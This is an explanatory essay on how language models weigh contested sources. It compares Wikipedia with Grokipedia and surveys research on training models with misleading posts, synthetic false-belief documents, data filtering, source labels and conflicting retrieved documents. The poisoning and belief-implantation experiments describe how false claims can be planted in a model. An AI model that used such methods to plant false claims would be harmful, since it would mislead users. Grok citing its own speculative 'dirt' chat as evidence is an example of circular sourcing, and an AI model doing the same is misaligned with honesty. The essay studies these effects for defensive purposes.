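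Which editors stay to argue may matter more. The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson found that Wikipedia's treatment of sources led it to take sides against pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. He also found that editors more sympathetic to those ideas, or to conservatism, became discontented and sometimes left. Wikipedia probably became more accurate as a result. But if the remaining editors share more assumptions, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached the same view independently.

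*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) describes earlier research that found mostly left-leaning framing in both Wikipedia and its machine-written rival, Grokipedia. That supports part of the critics' case, but the leaning could come from the editors' wording or the available sources rather than from the ratings.

### What Grokipedia cites instead

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025, and Musk presented it as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he considered biased. xAI's language model, Grok, writes the articles and chooses the citations. Readers can suggest corrections but can't edit the text.

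Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected nearly all of the roughly 885,000 articles available at launch and compared them with Wikipedia's. They classified the citations by Wikipedia's source list and by reliability scores that combine several outside ratings.

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to generally reliable sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
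| Citations to generally unreliable sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to blacklisted sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Citations to sites with an outside score of at least 0.6 out of 1 | 27.4% | 21.3% |
| Articles with at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |

Wikipedia has an advantage on its own list, because its editors already avoid the sources they rate badly. The outside scores are a fairer test, and Wikipedia does better on those too. But neither measure covers most of the citations. The figures for whole articles exaggerate the difference, because Grokipedia's articles were longer and the site cited about twice as many sources, so each article had more chances to include a bad one. Triedman worked part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, part of the organisation behind Wikipedia. He disclosed this, and he and Mantzarlis released their data so that others could check the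 counts.

Triedman and Mantzarlis give an unusually clear example of circular reporting. A user on Musk's social network X asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt. Grok produced a list labeled as partly solid and partly speculative, and Grokipedia's article on Verhofstadt then cited that conversation as a source. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 citations to shared Grok conversations, a tiny fraction of the total, but a reader could easily mistake one for independent support.

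Those figures come from Grokipedia's first version, which xAI has since revised. In September 2026, Mehdizadeh and colleagues collected 1,000 pairs of articles on heavily edited subjects, with nearly 600,000 citations. Grokipedia still relied more than Wikipedia on user-generated content and on publications from campaign groups and think tanks, and less on journalism and academic work. These categories don't measure a source's quality, and a campaign group's report may be excellent. Still, Grokipedia's readers are more likely than Wikipedia's to encounter claims from investigative advocacy, and xAI has not published a process for deciding which of those claims to trust.

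The finding about academic work seems to contradict Triedman and Mantzarlis, who counted 19 academic sites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited domains and two among Wikipedia's. Triedman and Mantzarlis classified websites, while Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified each cited work. A site such as ResearchGate looks academic but also hosts papers that nobody has reviewed. The two studies also used different articles and versions of Grokipedia, so the mix of sources they examined may really have differed.

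### Which rules a model could apply

A model could easily copy the practice of rating a source by subject, but working out which subject a claim belongs to can be difficult. For example, an ADL count of antisemitic incidents at American universities could fall under either of two ratings, depending on how many of the incidents were protests about Gaza. In such cases, the model should look at how the ADL counted incidents rather than pick a rating.

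Attribution is simpler, since "the SPLC lists this organisation as a hate group" is accurate whether or not the label is fair. The model still has to decide whether to include the label, which a user asking for the organisation's address probably doesn't need.

A model could also require stronger evidence for accusations against living people, and refuse to repeat one that appears only in a self-published source. It would first have to confirm that it had the right person, because careful sourcing doesn't help if the model attaches the accusation to the wrong name. *LLMpedia* (2026) describes Grokipedia articles that confused a politician with a basketball player and combined three people into one.

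The ratings are harder to automate. A model could collect an organisation's errors and retractions faster than 120 volunteers. But somebody has to decide how many errors are too many, or whether a pending indictment matters. People can challenge those decisions on a public noticeboard, but they can't challenge a private score inside a model in the same way. Developers could copy Wikipedia's ratings instead, but they would also copy any political bias in them, and the ratings go out of date. It seems best for a model to treat a rating as a starting estimate, check when editors last discussed it, and give more weight to evidence about the particular claim.

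A model shouldn't copy Wikipedia's ban on original research. If a user asks about the river-town plant and the permit office's files are online, the model should itself compare the readings with the limit and show the user how. A Wikipedia editor might have to wait for a newspaper to make the same comparison.

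## What a model keeps from misleading posts: the Australian bushfire experiment

A Wikipedia editor can keep a self-published accusation out of an article, but a language model may already have learned it from the original page. Models don't reliably retain whole pages, so it matters which parts of a misleading page they keep. Tian and Rizoiu studied this in *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), using Facebook posts about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. The posts are much shorter than an activist's dossier, but they attach a false description to a genuine official figure, as dossiers often do.

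### From 183 legal actions to 183 arsonists

On 6 January 2020, New South Wales police announced that they had taken legal action against 183 people for bushfire-related offences since 8 November. The Beagle's *Police take legal action against more than 180 people* (2020) contains the full announcement. The legal action ranged from cautions to criminal charges, and police had charged only 24 people with deliberately lighting bushfires. Another 53 had allegedly ignored a total fire ban, and 47 had allegedly dropped a lit cigarette or match. One man had allegedly cooked food in scrubland during a ban, according to AAP FactCheck's *Are arson figures on social media a bushfire beat-up?* (2021).

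The next day, News Corp ran the figure under the headline "Arson arrest toll soars". Facebook users wrote that police had arrested 183 arsonists or made "over 180 arrests for arson". AAP FactCheck rated a similar post false. Many people who spread the story wanted to show that arson, not climate change, had caused the fires. *Bushfires, bots and arson claims*, published in The Conversation, describes about 300 Twitter accounts that pushed this message, many of which behaved like bots or trolls.

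A state inquiry later found that lightning and embers from other fires had started most of the bushfires, according to BBC's *Australia fires*. The inquiry found only 11 cases of people deliberately trying to light one. That number isn't directly comparable with the 24 people charged, because the charges were still allegations.

The Facebook users had changed the police announcement in two ways, and a model could learn either change without the other. They raised the number of people accused of deliberately lighting fires from 24 to 183, and they described charges and cautions as arrests for arson.

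### How the experiment worked

Tian and Rizoiu used a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They call it Qwen3.5 in their description of the case study, but in their appendices they list the older Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, for every bushfire run. They trained the model further on one of three sets of text: the misleading posts, corrected versions of the same posts, or neutral background text. The posts came from a Facebook collection also used in *Before It's Too Late* (2025), a study on predicting how much engagement misinformation will get.

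Each run used the same amount of text, and 100 passages from the false posts made up 1.76% of it. The researchers repeated each kind of training with three random seeds, which vary the details of a run. They gave each model 12 prompts asking for summaries, interpretations, opinions and public briefings about the fires. No prompt contained the false claim, and ten of them didn't mention arson. Two people labelled the answers without knowing how each model was trained, and they agreed on every label for the arrest claim.

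All the models were also trained on some accurate passages about the police action, which included the fact that 183 people had faced legal action of some kind. So the training text that contained the false posts also contained the correct meaning of the number. That text was a little like a dossier that prints genuine records under a misleading title.

This training was more concentrated than a model's usual exposure to a real dossier. In pretraining, the dossier might appear once among billions of pages, along with news reports and fact-checks that contradict it. Here the researchers trained the model on 100 false passages in a short burst after pretraining and tested it soon afterwards. In one run they used only 25 false passages, and the model still made the arrest claim in 6 of 12 answers. This suggests that fewer passages may be enough, though one run can't show how the effect depends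 on their number.

*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) also found that continued training on plausible falsehoods could replace specific facts without reducing a model's overall performance. At poisoning ratios of 50% to 100%, over 55% of responses changed from correct to false. These ratios are very high, so the result is better evidence for the general mechanism than for any prediction about ordinary web data.

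### The story survived without the number

In 15 of 36 answers, models trained on the false posts wrote that police had arrested people for arson. The claim appeared in 3 of 36 answers after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. The original model never made the claim. Thirteen of the 15 answers replied to prompts that didn't mention arson, and seven of the nine requests for a public briefing produced the claim. The three runs on false posts varied a lot, with the claim in 5, 2 and 8 of 12 answers, but no run on corrected or neutral text produced it more than once.

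Only seven of the 15 answers gave the figure 183. Others gave numbers such as 13, 18 or 133. One briefing included the claim that "13 people were arrested for arson", a number that was in neither the posts nor the police announcement. Searching the answers for 183 would have missed more than half of the arrest claims.

Models trained on the corrected posts showed almost the opposite pattern, often describing the legal action correctly but getting the number wrong. For example, they wrote that police had charged 14 people over alleged deliberately lit fires. They gave a wrong charge count in 18 of 36 answers, about as often as the models trained on the false posts (17 of 36). The models trained on neutral text did so only twice, probably because they were less likely to mention charges.

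A model this small makes many other mistakes. One trained on neutral text generated the claim that bushfire activity in the state was low on 6 January 2020, in the middle of the disaster. A larger model might retain the number better, which could make it either more accurate or better at repeating the full false claim.

### Changing the number and the wording separately

The Facebook posts changed the number and the wording together, so the first experiment couldn't show which change led the models to learn the arrest claim. Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages that paired each number with each description. They trained three models on each combination and asked each model four new questions, which gave 12 answers per combination.

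| Number in the training passages | Description in the training passages | Answers claiming arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charges over alleged deliberately lit fires | 0% | 0% |
| 24 | Arrests for arson | 58.3% | 0% |
| 183 | Charges over alleged deliberately lit fires | 0% | 41.7% |
| 183 | Arrests for arson | 66.7% | 41.7% |

The models learned the arrest claim from the arrest wording, even when the number in the training passages was correct. Training on the inflated number without that wording never produced the claim. The rates of 58.3% and 66.7% differ by only one answer out of 12, so there is no good evidence that the inflated number made the arrest claim more likely. When the researchers gave these models the 12 original prompts, the claim appeared in 14 of 36 answers after training on the arrest wording with the correct number, and in 16 of 36 after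 training on it with the false number. It never appeared after training on the charges wording.

The arrest wording also kept the accurate description out of the models' answers. Models that had read about charges mentioned them in at least half of their answers, while models that had read about arrests never mentioned charges. The two descriptions differed in length, so the passages also displaced different amounts of background text. But the effect was large and appeared in all three seeds, so length is an unlikely explanation.

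It is less clear how misleading some of these answers were. "24 people arrested for arson" leaves out that the charges were unproven, and the police announcement didn't mention whether officers had arrested the 24, but it distorts the facts much less than "183 people arrested for arson". An answer with 13 arrests even understates how many people police had charged. The score of 15 out of 36 therefore measures how often the models repeated the false description, though some repetitions would mislead a reader far more than others.

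In a dossier, the wording can do more damage because there may be no record to support it, whatever the figure. If a model learned from the river-town dossier that the plant "poisoned a town", it could correctly report 24 breaches and still repeat an accusation that no health data supports.

### Wrong numbers and the decisions based on them

Tian and Rizoiu also tested whether a false number could affect a decision after a model had stopped repeating it exactly. They asked each model 16 questions about how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires. They checked whether each reply was above 50 and whether it was above 100, as an official might when deciding whether a problem was serious enough to act on. The true figure, 24, is below both thresholds. With three models for each kind of training, this gave 96 outcomes.

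At the end of training, 86 of the 96 outcomes were wrong for models trained on the false posts, 68 for models trained on neutral text and 48 for models trained on the corrected posts. None of the models gave the correct figure of 24. The corrected training still helped because a wrong figure below 50 leads to the same decision as the right one.

A quarter of the way through training, 22 of 48 replies from the models trained on the false posts were exactly 183, and by the end 3 of 48 were. Wrong outcomes rose from 78 to 86 over the same period. Most of the early replies of 183 had changed to 133, which is also above both thresholds. A developer watching for 183 would have thought the problem had almost disappeared.

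The false posts can't account for most of the 86 errors, since neutral training led to 68. Models that had never seen the posts also tended to drift towards 133. The difference of 18 outcomes is a better estimate of the harm, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because each reply counts twice. The researchers, not the models, made the decisions by applying the thresholds to the models' replies.

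### Why checking the figures isn't enough

If a developer asks a model how many people were involved and accepts any answer that contains 24, the reply "24 people were arrested for arson" wrongly passes. To catch the error, the developer also has to check whether the model correctly states what police did to those people and why.

Splitting an answer into small claims and checking each one would help, as long as one is about the arrests. But *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, reports mixed evidence for this approach because splitting a claim can introduce new errors. The survey also cites the argument that a logically sound claim can mislead readers who infer more from it than its premises support. For example, "Police took action against 183 people during the bushfires" is true, but many readers would take it to mean that there were 183 arsonists.

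Larger models also have trouble correcting slanted writing, even when they have the text in front of them. Liu (2026), in *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, used a model to make 540 slanted versions of 60 news articles without changing the facts. Some versions used loaded words, some changed the grammar to make a person more or less prominent, and others changed the order of the information. Models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families then tried to identify the slant and rewrite the articles fairly. They scored about 0.84 out of 1 for preserving the facts but undid only 4.4% to 6.8% of the slanted changes.

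Recognising the slant helped the models very little. Even when they correctly identified its type and direction, they undid only 7.1% of the changes. They did worst on changes to the order of information, reversing between 1.2% and 3.8% of them. These figures may be too harsh, because a rewrite might become fairer in ways that Liu's measure doesn't count. They are still a good reason not to assume that a model that has kept the facts has also removed the framing.

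Wording can affect a model's judgement as well as its writing. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models from four families with different headlines for the same news. The headlines changed how misleading and how severe the models judged the stories to be.

### How similar is this to human memory?

Tian and Rizoiu compare their results with fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store exact details separately from the general meaning, or gist, and usually forget the details sooner. *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* gives the example of a witness who may remember a bank robbery for longer than the colour of the robber's jacket. People seem to remember numbers in a similar way. According to *Linear Spatial–Numeric Associations Aid Memory for Single Numbers*, they hold an exact figure only briefly but keep a sense of "more"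 or "a lot" for longer.

The bushfire models showed what looks like a similar pattern, losing the figure 183 but keeping the arson story and the impression that the number was large. However, there are simpler explanations. The posts gave the number in two ways, as 183 and as "over 180", but both versions described the people as arsonists or the arrests as being for arson. Fading memory also can't explain the drift to 133 after neutral training, because those models were not trained on the posts.

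Other research gives the comparison only partial support. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) gave models versions of well-known human memory tests. Like people, the models falsely recognised words that were related to a list but hadn't been on it. But they didn't remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, as people do, and they coped better than people with meaningless material. The researchers put the lists in the models' prompts, so these results may not apply to what models learn in training.

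Psychologists have also found that people keep using a false explanation after reading a correction. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* describes a typical experiment, in which participants read that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused a warehouse fire, and then read that this was false. Many still mention the liquids when they explain the explosions. One likely reason, according to *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, is that a bare correction removes the cause without offering another. By that reasoning, a correction of the arson story should mention lightning and embers as well as the 24 charges. The bushfire experiment didn't test this on models, because the models that read the corrected posts had never read the false ones.

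### What later correction repaired

Tian and Rizoiu did test later correction in a different experiment, using false statements about capital cities. In one version, they replaced the true statements with false ones, then trained the models on the truth. The models went back to preferring the right capital in 96.4% to 100% of direct comparisons. But in a game where a fixed rule used the models' yes-or-no answers to choose the capital from eight cities, the choice was right only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Models that had received the same correction without the earlier falsehoods scored 88.4%. When the researchers instead added the false statements alongside the true ones, the corrected models scored 82.7%. This second version may be the better guide to ordinary training, because the web usually contains both true and false accounts, although some of the comparison models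 also did badly there.

In the bushfire experiment, putting the record in the prompt worked better than one might expect from such a small model. When the researchers gave the models trained on the false posts a correct explanation of the different kinds of police action, without the numbers, the arrest claim disappeared from all 12 answers. Three answers still had the wrong number of charges, and one included legal categories the model had made up. When the prompt contained the correct numbers, every model chose them in all ten comparisons. The models may well have kept the false story without using it, so they could repeat it when somebody asks without supplying the police figures.

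## Filtering, labelling or rewriting such documents in training data

The bushfire models stopped repeating the arson story when researchers put the police record in the prompt, but nobody can prepare such a record for every accusation on the web. The alternative is to change the training data. A developer can drop a dossier, keep it, label its source or rewrite its claims. Currently, developers mostly leave this choice to automatic filters that weren't designed for dossiers.

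### How Dolma 3 selects web pages

The companies behind the leading chatbots publish little about their filters, so the best descriptions come from reports on open models. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit that also released the training data, Dolma 3. The institute's researchers started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public web archive, with a cut-off at the end of 2024.

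They first applied simple rules, removing addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, then pages that were very short or very long, full of symbols, repetitive or not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents.

Next they removed duplicates in three passes. Deleting exact copies cut the collection to 12.8 billion documents. Among nearly identical pages, such as those differing only in their headers or footers, they kept the version that Common Crawl had collected most recently, which left 9.8 billion. Finally, they deleted repeated passages of at least 500 bytes (roughly 80 words), keeping at least one occurrence of each.

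This would reduce the river-town dossier and its two reposts to a single copy, if the bloggers copied it word for word. But the surviving copy may be a blogger's, because the rule keeps the latest version rather than the original. The author may well have given her name and mentioned her lawsuit in the header or footer, which a blogger could leave out. The third pass could also delete disclosures. If a short seller prints the same long paragraph about its financial interest in every report, the pass would probably remove that paragraph from most of them and leave the accusations.

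The researchers then used classifiers, small programs that sort text, to assign each page to one of 24 topics, such as politics, and to give it a quality score. Within each topic, they divided the pages into 20 tiers by score. To decide how much of each topic to include, they trained many tiny models on different mixtures and measured how well each model predicted the answers to benchmark questions. The best mixture contained far more science, maths and software than the web does. They also repeated the highest-scoring pages and dropped the lowest. In their example, the bottom 40% of pages are removed and the top 5% appear seven times. The final mix includes 3.15 billion different web pages, about one for every 80 documents they started with.

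A political page's tier depends only on how its score compares with those of other political pages, so low scores can't remove the whole subject. But none of these steps checks whether a claim is true, whether an editor approved it or what its author stands to gain.

Campaigners often publish their dossiers as PDFs, which Dolma 3 handles separately. The researchers collected PDFs mainly from academic sites, so few dossiers are likely to be among them, but the filtering rules could keep a dossier's accusations while removing the records behind them. The researchers removed PDFs that were more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers, and deleted web addresses from the rest. A permit office's list of 730 readings would probably exceed both limits, while a forty-page dossier about those readings would probably be kept without the links to its evidence.

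### What the quality score measures

The Olmo researchers trained their quality classifier on examples of good text and of ordinary web text. The good examples came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and from three collections of instructions and chatbot conversations. A high score therefore means a page looks more like a helpful explanation than like a typical web page.

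Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, analysed filters of this kind. With an ideal classifier, a page's score depends only on a likelihood ratio, *r*, which is how many times more probable the page's text is among the good examples than in ordinary web text:

score = r ÷ (1 + r)

If *r* is 3, the score is 0.75. The arithmetic is the same as for the dossier's newsletter evidence, but here 0.75 is the probability that the page is one of the good examples, if the classifier saw equal numbers of good and ordinary pages. The score doesn't measure whether a plant's managers hid anything.

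Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on text selected by such filters. One filter used two of the Olmo team's example sets, including ELI5. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' scores on school science questions. But with most sets of good examples, very strict filtering made the models worse at predicting the good examples, so the filters weren't simply finding more text like those examples.

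The researchers also tested whether the score measures general quality. If it does, training on high-scoring text should help a model predict even messy text, because clean text is easier to learn from. They found that pattern with mixtures of clean and messy documents, but not with text that the filters had selected. They concluded that the score is closer to a measure of style or subject matter.

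That experiment didn't test factual accuracy, but the Olmo classifier probably doesn't detect errors, because it uses fastText, a quick method that scores a page from its words and short phrases. Changing "24 breaches" to "240 breaches" would hardly affect the score, and a false accusation should score about as well as an equally well-written true one.

There is little evidence on which political or self-published pages these filters remove. Older filters favoured a different style. *Data Caricatures* (2025) describes the filter for Google's PaLM model, which used Wikipedia, books and web pages linked to by Reddit users as examples of good text. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) cites a finding that such classifiers may remove good writing in dialect or colloquial language. If that also applies to campaign material, a resident who writes the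 way she speaks would be at a disadvantage against a group with a communications team, regardless of who had the better evidence.

Larger models could apply a better standard than fastText. *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026) includes a model prompt for finding problems in samples of training text, which lists factual accuracy among the qualities of good data. But the model gets only two tools, one for reading a list of known problems and one for adding to it. With these, it might detect that a dossier's title overstates what its records show, but it couldn't look up the records themselves.

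### Dropping or keeping the dossier

Each of the four policies would lose something different from the river-town dossier.

| Policy | What the model could still learn from it | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Drop it | Nothing | The 24 breaches, if nobody else has published them |
| Keep it | Everything in it, including "poisoned a town" | Often, the memory of who made each claim |
| Label its source | The same claims, with a note about the author | The differences between claims, since one label covers them all |
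| Rewrite its claims | The breaches as a record and the concealment as an accusation | The author's own words, and anything the rewriting model misread |

None of these policies would recover the manager's letter to the council, which the author left out.

A developer has good reasons to drop the dossier. A chatbot with a search tool can still fetch the page from the web and read it alongside the company's reply, and the developer avoids teaching the model an unproven accusation against identifiable managers. But a model without a search tool couldn't mention the breaches, and a model with one might have no reason to search for them when somebody asks a general question about the town. A rule against all self-published advocacy would lose much more. In 2014 it would have excluded Bellingcat's route for the missile launcher, eight years before a court confirmed most of it.

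*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) offers some support for filtering less. Its experiments compared standard and looser filters on a small pool of web text, about 670 million tokens (word fragments). One standard set of filters left 13% of the pool. The paper concludes that pretraining is "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text. But this finding is about how well models learn in general, and a model that learns well could still repeat a false accusation.

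In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) give a rough idea of how much one dossier would affect a model. They trained Meta's Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters, on invented documents that supported a false claim. The model usually needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, each about 500 tokens long, before its answers reflected the claim. The bushfire researchers got an effect from far fewer passages, but in a much smaller model. In either case, a single page among billions will probably have very little effect on a model, whether the page is true or false. Both the loss from dropping one dossier and the risk of keeping it are therefore smaller than they seem.

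The risk is greater when hundreds of sites retell an accusation in their own words. Dolma 3's duplicate removal wouldn't catch these retellings. Slocum and colleagues also found that varied documents were much more effective than paraphrases of a single text at getting a model to apply a false claim in new situations.

### Do models take notice of labels?

Slocum and colleagues tested 24 false claims, ranging from a new law of gravity to a plausible story about a golfer turning down a rival tour. For each claim, they trained a model on 40,000 documents supporting it, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. They measured what they call belief, which includes using the claim in related tasks and sticking to it when challenged.

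To test whether authority matters, they attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions in one version of the documents, attributed them to invented ones in another, and named no recognisable people or institutions in a third. Belief was about the same in all three. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief on some tests, although that revision changed more than the tone. It mattered more that the documents agreed with each other and stated the claim directly.

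The researchers then put a warning at the top of every document, saying that somebody had inserted it into the training data to make models believe something false. A longer version also identified the false parts. Both warnings reduced belief in blatant falsehoods, such as false claims about the law of gravity, but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones. The model could understand the warnings, and it easily recognised that the documents were false when asked whether they were trustworthy, but it didn't seem to apply that understanding while learning from them.

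This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to label dossiers, because the accusations in them are usually plausible. A label such as "unverified claims by a campaigner" is also a much weaker warning than "this is false".

The researchers did prevent belief with one instruction. They turned the training text into chats and told the model that the claims were false but that it had to pretend they were true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer treated the claims as true. The approach worked only partly with ordinary documents. It would also be too broad for a dossier, since the model would presumably disregard the 24 breaches along with the poisoning.

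Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024, first published in 2023) had more success with labels in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They replaced the names in facts about 4,000 famous people with random strings of letters. Short definitions linked each string to a person, for example "xyz" to Cleopatra, and each definition began with one of two meaningless tags.

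In the first stage, a model with 2.8 billion parameters was trained on these definitions along with questions and answers about the people. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the other tag never did. The second stage used only new definitions, some with each tag. The model then answered questions about the new strings more accurately when their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but persisted over 20 runs, and it was larger in bigger models and when the tag predicted accuracy better.

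The effect was also fragile, appearing only when the person's name came last in the definition. When the researchers asked the model directly who a string stood for, it answered better with a tag it had never seen before than with the reliable tag. They couldn't fully explain this result.

The results most likely differ because the model in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment could learn what the tags meant, since using a tag helped it predict other text in its training data. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, each model was trained on only one version of the documents, all supporting the same claim, so it never had to choose between a credible source and a doubtful one. Training on 40,000 documents may also have made the claim so familiar that its source hardly mattered.

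Source labels might therefore work for publishers with a track record. A model trained on a short seller's old reports, together with the later court rulings and corrected accounts, could learn how much to trust that short seller. The woman in the river town has published nothing before, so the model would have no track record to learn from. Reliability in this experiment also meant agreement with the rest of the training data. If a campaigner is right while the company and the newspapers repeat the same mistake, a model could learn to discount the campaigner.

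### Adding web addresses

The easiest label to add is a page's web address, which Common Crawl already records. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the name of each page's website before its text for the first 90% of training. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. Across ten tests, their 1.6-billion-parameter model did as well on average as an ordinary model trained on 50% more text.

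Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found a similar gain. With full web addresses, a model needed only 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them. Adding a score from 0 to 5 for each page's educational quality did not noticeably speed up training, perhaps because the scale was too coarse. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) later found that a finer version of the score sped up training about as much as addresses did. Using both together brought no lasting improvement.

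Better training efficiency does not show that these models learn which websites to trust. Gao and colleagues replaced each website's name with a random string and got the same average score, 56.7%, so the model needed only a marker of which pages belonged together. In principle, it could still have learned a reputation for each string, as in the experiment with random tags. But short descriptions of a page's topic, which don't identify the source, worked almost as well (56.6%).

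That study came closest to testing truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. Website names raised the score from 35.2% to 38.5%. Ordinary training on more text raised it to 37.8%, so most of the gain may come from general improvement. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so the 0.7-point difference could easily be chance. They didn't test whether the model could decide which of two conflicting sources to believe.

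Putting a web address in front of a question can change a model's answer. When Gao and colleagues put the address of a trivia site in front of common-sense questions, their model got 60.9% right. With the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts, it got 53.6%. The model had evidently learned to associate each site with a kind of writing. That could be useful, but it is far from enough to weigh a particular accusation on a site that may also publish genuine records.

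Training with labels can make a model worse at short prompts. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, compared models trained on sequences of symbols from artificial grammars, with and without labels identifying the rules behind each sequence. They then asked the models to complete new sequences without labels. Given five symbols, models trained without labels succeeded 81% of the time, and models trained with full labels never did. Given 50 symbols, the rates were 83% and 82%. The models trained with labels had relied on them and needed more text to work out the rules without them.

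The effect on real web pages seems much milder. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi found that the benefit of web addresses nearly disappeared when the prompt contained no worked examples, but the model still did about as well as an ordinary model. Many people ask chatbots short questions without examples, so they might get little benefit.

### Rewriting the claims

A label covers a whole page, but a dossier's records and inferences need different treatment. Rewriting could put the source into each sentence. Suppose the dossier states that "managers hid 24 toxic breaches while they poisoned a town". A rewriting model would split this into separate claims, search the dossier for the evidence behind each one, and write something like this:

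> Permit records list 24 breaches of the plant's discharge limit. A resident who is suing the plant alleges that its managers hid the breaches. The resident's evidence is that the company's newsletter never mentioned them. The resident also alleges that the plant poisoned the town, but gives no data on exposure or illness.

Every sentence needs its own source because training pipelines cut long documents into pieces, and a note at the top might be separated from the accusation. Rewriting also goes further than the warnings that Slocum and colleagues tested. Their documents still stated the false claim as fact below the warning, so the model still learned to predict those statements, whereas a model trained on the rewritten dossier would learn to predict "a resident alleges".

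The closest evidence that attribution might work comes from the bushfire experiment, in which models trained on corrected posts rarely claimed that police had arrested people for arson. But those corrections removed the false claim, whereas attribution leaves the accusation in the text, and a model might still learn it without learning its source.

The rewriting model could also introduce errors. It might drop the word "alleges" and turn an accusation into a fact, or write that "an activist claims" there were 24 breaches and make an official record sound like an opinion. It could also attach the accusation to the wrong manager, or fill a gap with a detail from a similar case. Human editors make these mistakes too, but one model rewriting millions of pages could repeat the same mistake throughout the training data.

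Even a rewrite that only improves the prose could do harm. In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's model, revise vague, inconsistent documents. Making the documents more consistent, or more direct in stating the false claim, substantially increased belief in it. Tidying up a rambling dossier could likewise make its accusation easier for a model to learn.

Developers already rewrite training text on a large scale, but for other purposes. For a later stage of Olmo 3's training, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to turn Reddit discussions of academic subjects into multiple-choice questions, which made up 5.9% of the text in that stage. In a test, a model trained on equal amounts of these questions and web pages scored more than two points higher on non-science multiple-choice tests than a model trained on web pages alone. Higher scores don't show that the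 rewriting was faithful, and the question format can remove attribution altogether by turning one commenter's opinion into the correct answer.

Rewriting doesn't always improve test scores either. The Olmo researchers also tried five kinds of rewritten web text from a dataset called Nemotron. They kept the question-and-answer pairs, but the other four kinds, including lists of extracted knowledge, did worse than ordinary pages. Splitting a dossier into attributed claims is closer to extracting knowledge than to writing questions, so it might lower scores too.

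The same kind of comparison could test attribution. A developer could collect dossiers whose main claims courts or regulators have since settled, then train separate copies of a model on the original, labelled and rewritten versions, and one copy on none of them. It would then ask each model about the claims without supplying the documents, and count how often the model reported the records correctly and how often it stated an unproven accusation as fact. Until somebody does this, it is probably safer to keep one copy of each original, with the author's name and disclosures intact, and to try rewriting only accusations against named people. Unproven accusations do the most harm when they name someone, and these are few enough for people to check a sample of the rewrites.

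## Which sources models side with when documents conflict

A search tool can fetch a dossier however developers handled it in training, perhaps along with the company's denial and two blogs that copied the accusation. The model then has to answer from documents that disagree. Researchers study these conflicts by changing one feature of a document, such as the name of its source, and measuring how the model's answer changes.

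### What persuaded models in 2024

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web pages that disagreed about questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave five models, including GPT-4, one passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and recorded which passage the answer agreed with. When they edited the passages, adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral didn't help, and sometimes made a passage less persuasive. Adding an opening line that said the text was about the user's question made it much more persuasive. If current models still respond this way, a page headed "Did the plant poison our town?" has an advantage over a table of permit readings, regardless of which has better evidence.

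Wan and colleagues removed web addresses, so they couldn't test whether the source mattered. In *Do Metadata and Appearance of the Retrieved Webpages Affect LLM's Reasoning*, Chiang and Lee (2024) swapped the labels on conflicting pages, so that the same text seemed to come from Wikipedia in one test and from WordPress, which hosts many personal blogs, in the other. Most models' answers hardly changed, although the models picked Wikipedia as more trustworthy when asked directly.

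Dates had a larger effect. In one of Chiang and Lee's tests on invented subjects, Meta's Llama 3 8B answered "no" 99.2% of the time when the page supporting "no" was from 2024 and the opposing page was from 2020. With the dates swapped, it answered "no" 32.8% of the time. A newer page is often a better guide to a changing situation, but a repost also has a later date than the dossier it copies.

### Invented facts from invented sources

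Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) used a more sensitive test in *Whose Facts Win?* and found that sources do matter. They tested 13 open-weight models (models anyone can download) from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters.

The researchers started with 373 invented people, buildings, organisations and other entities, and changed one fact at a time to make 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. For example, two tables about a woman named Sarah Kim might agree on everything except her date of birth. Because she doesn't exist, a model can't know the answer from its training. The sources were invented government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and social media users, so no real newspaper's reputation could affect the result.

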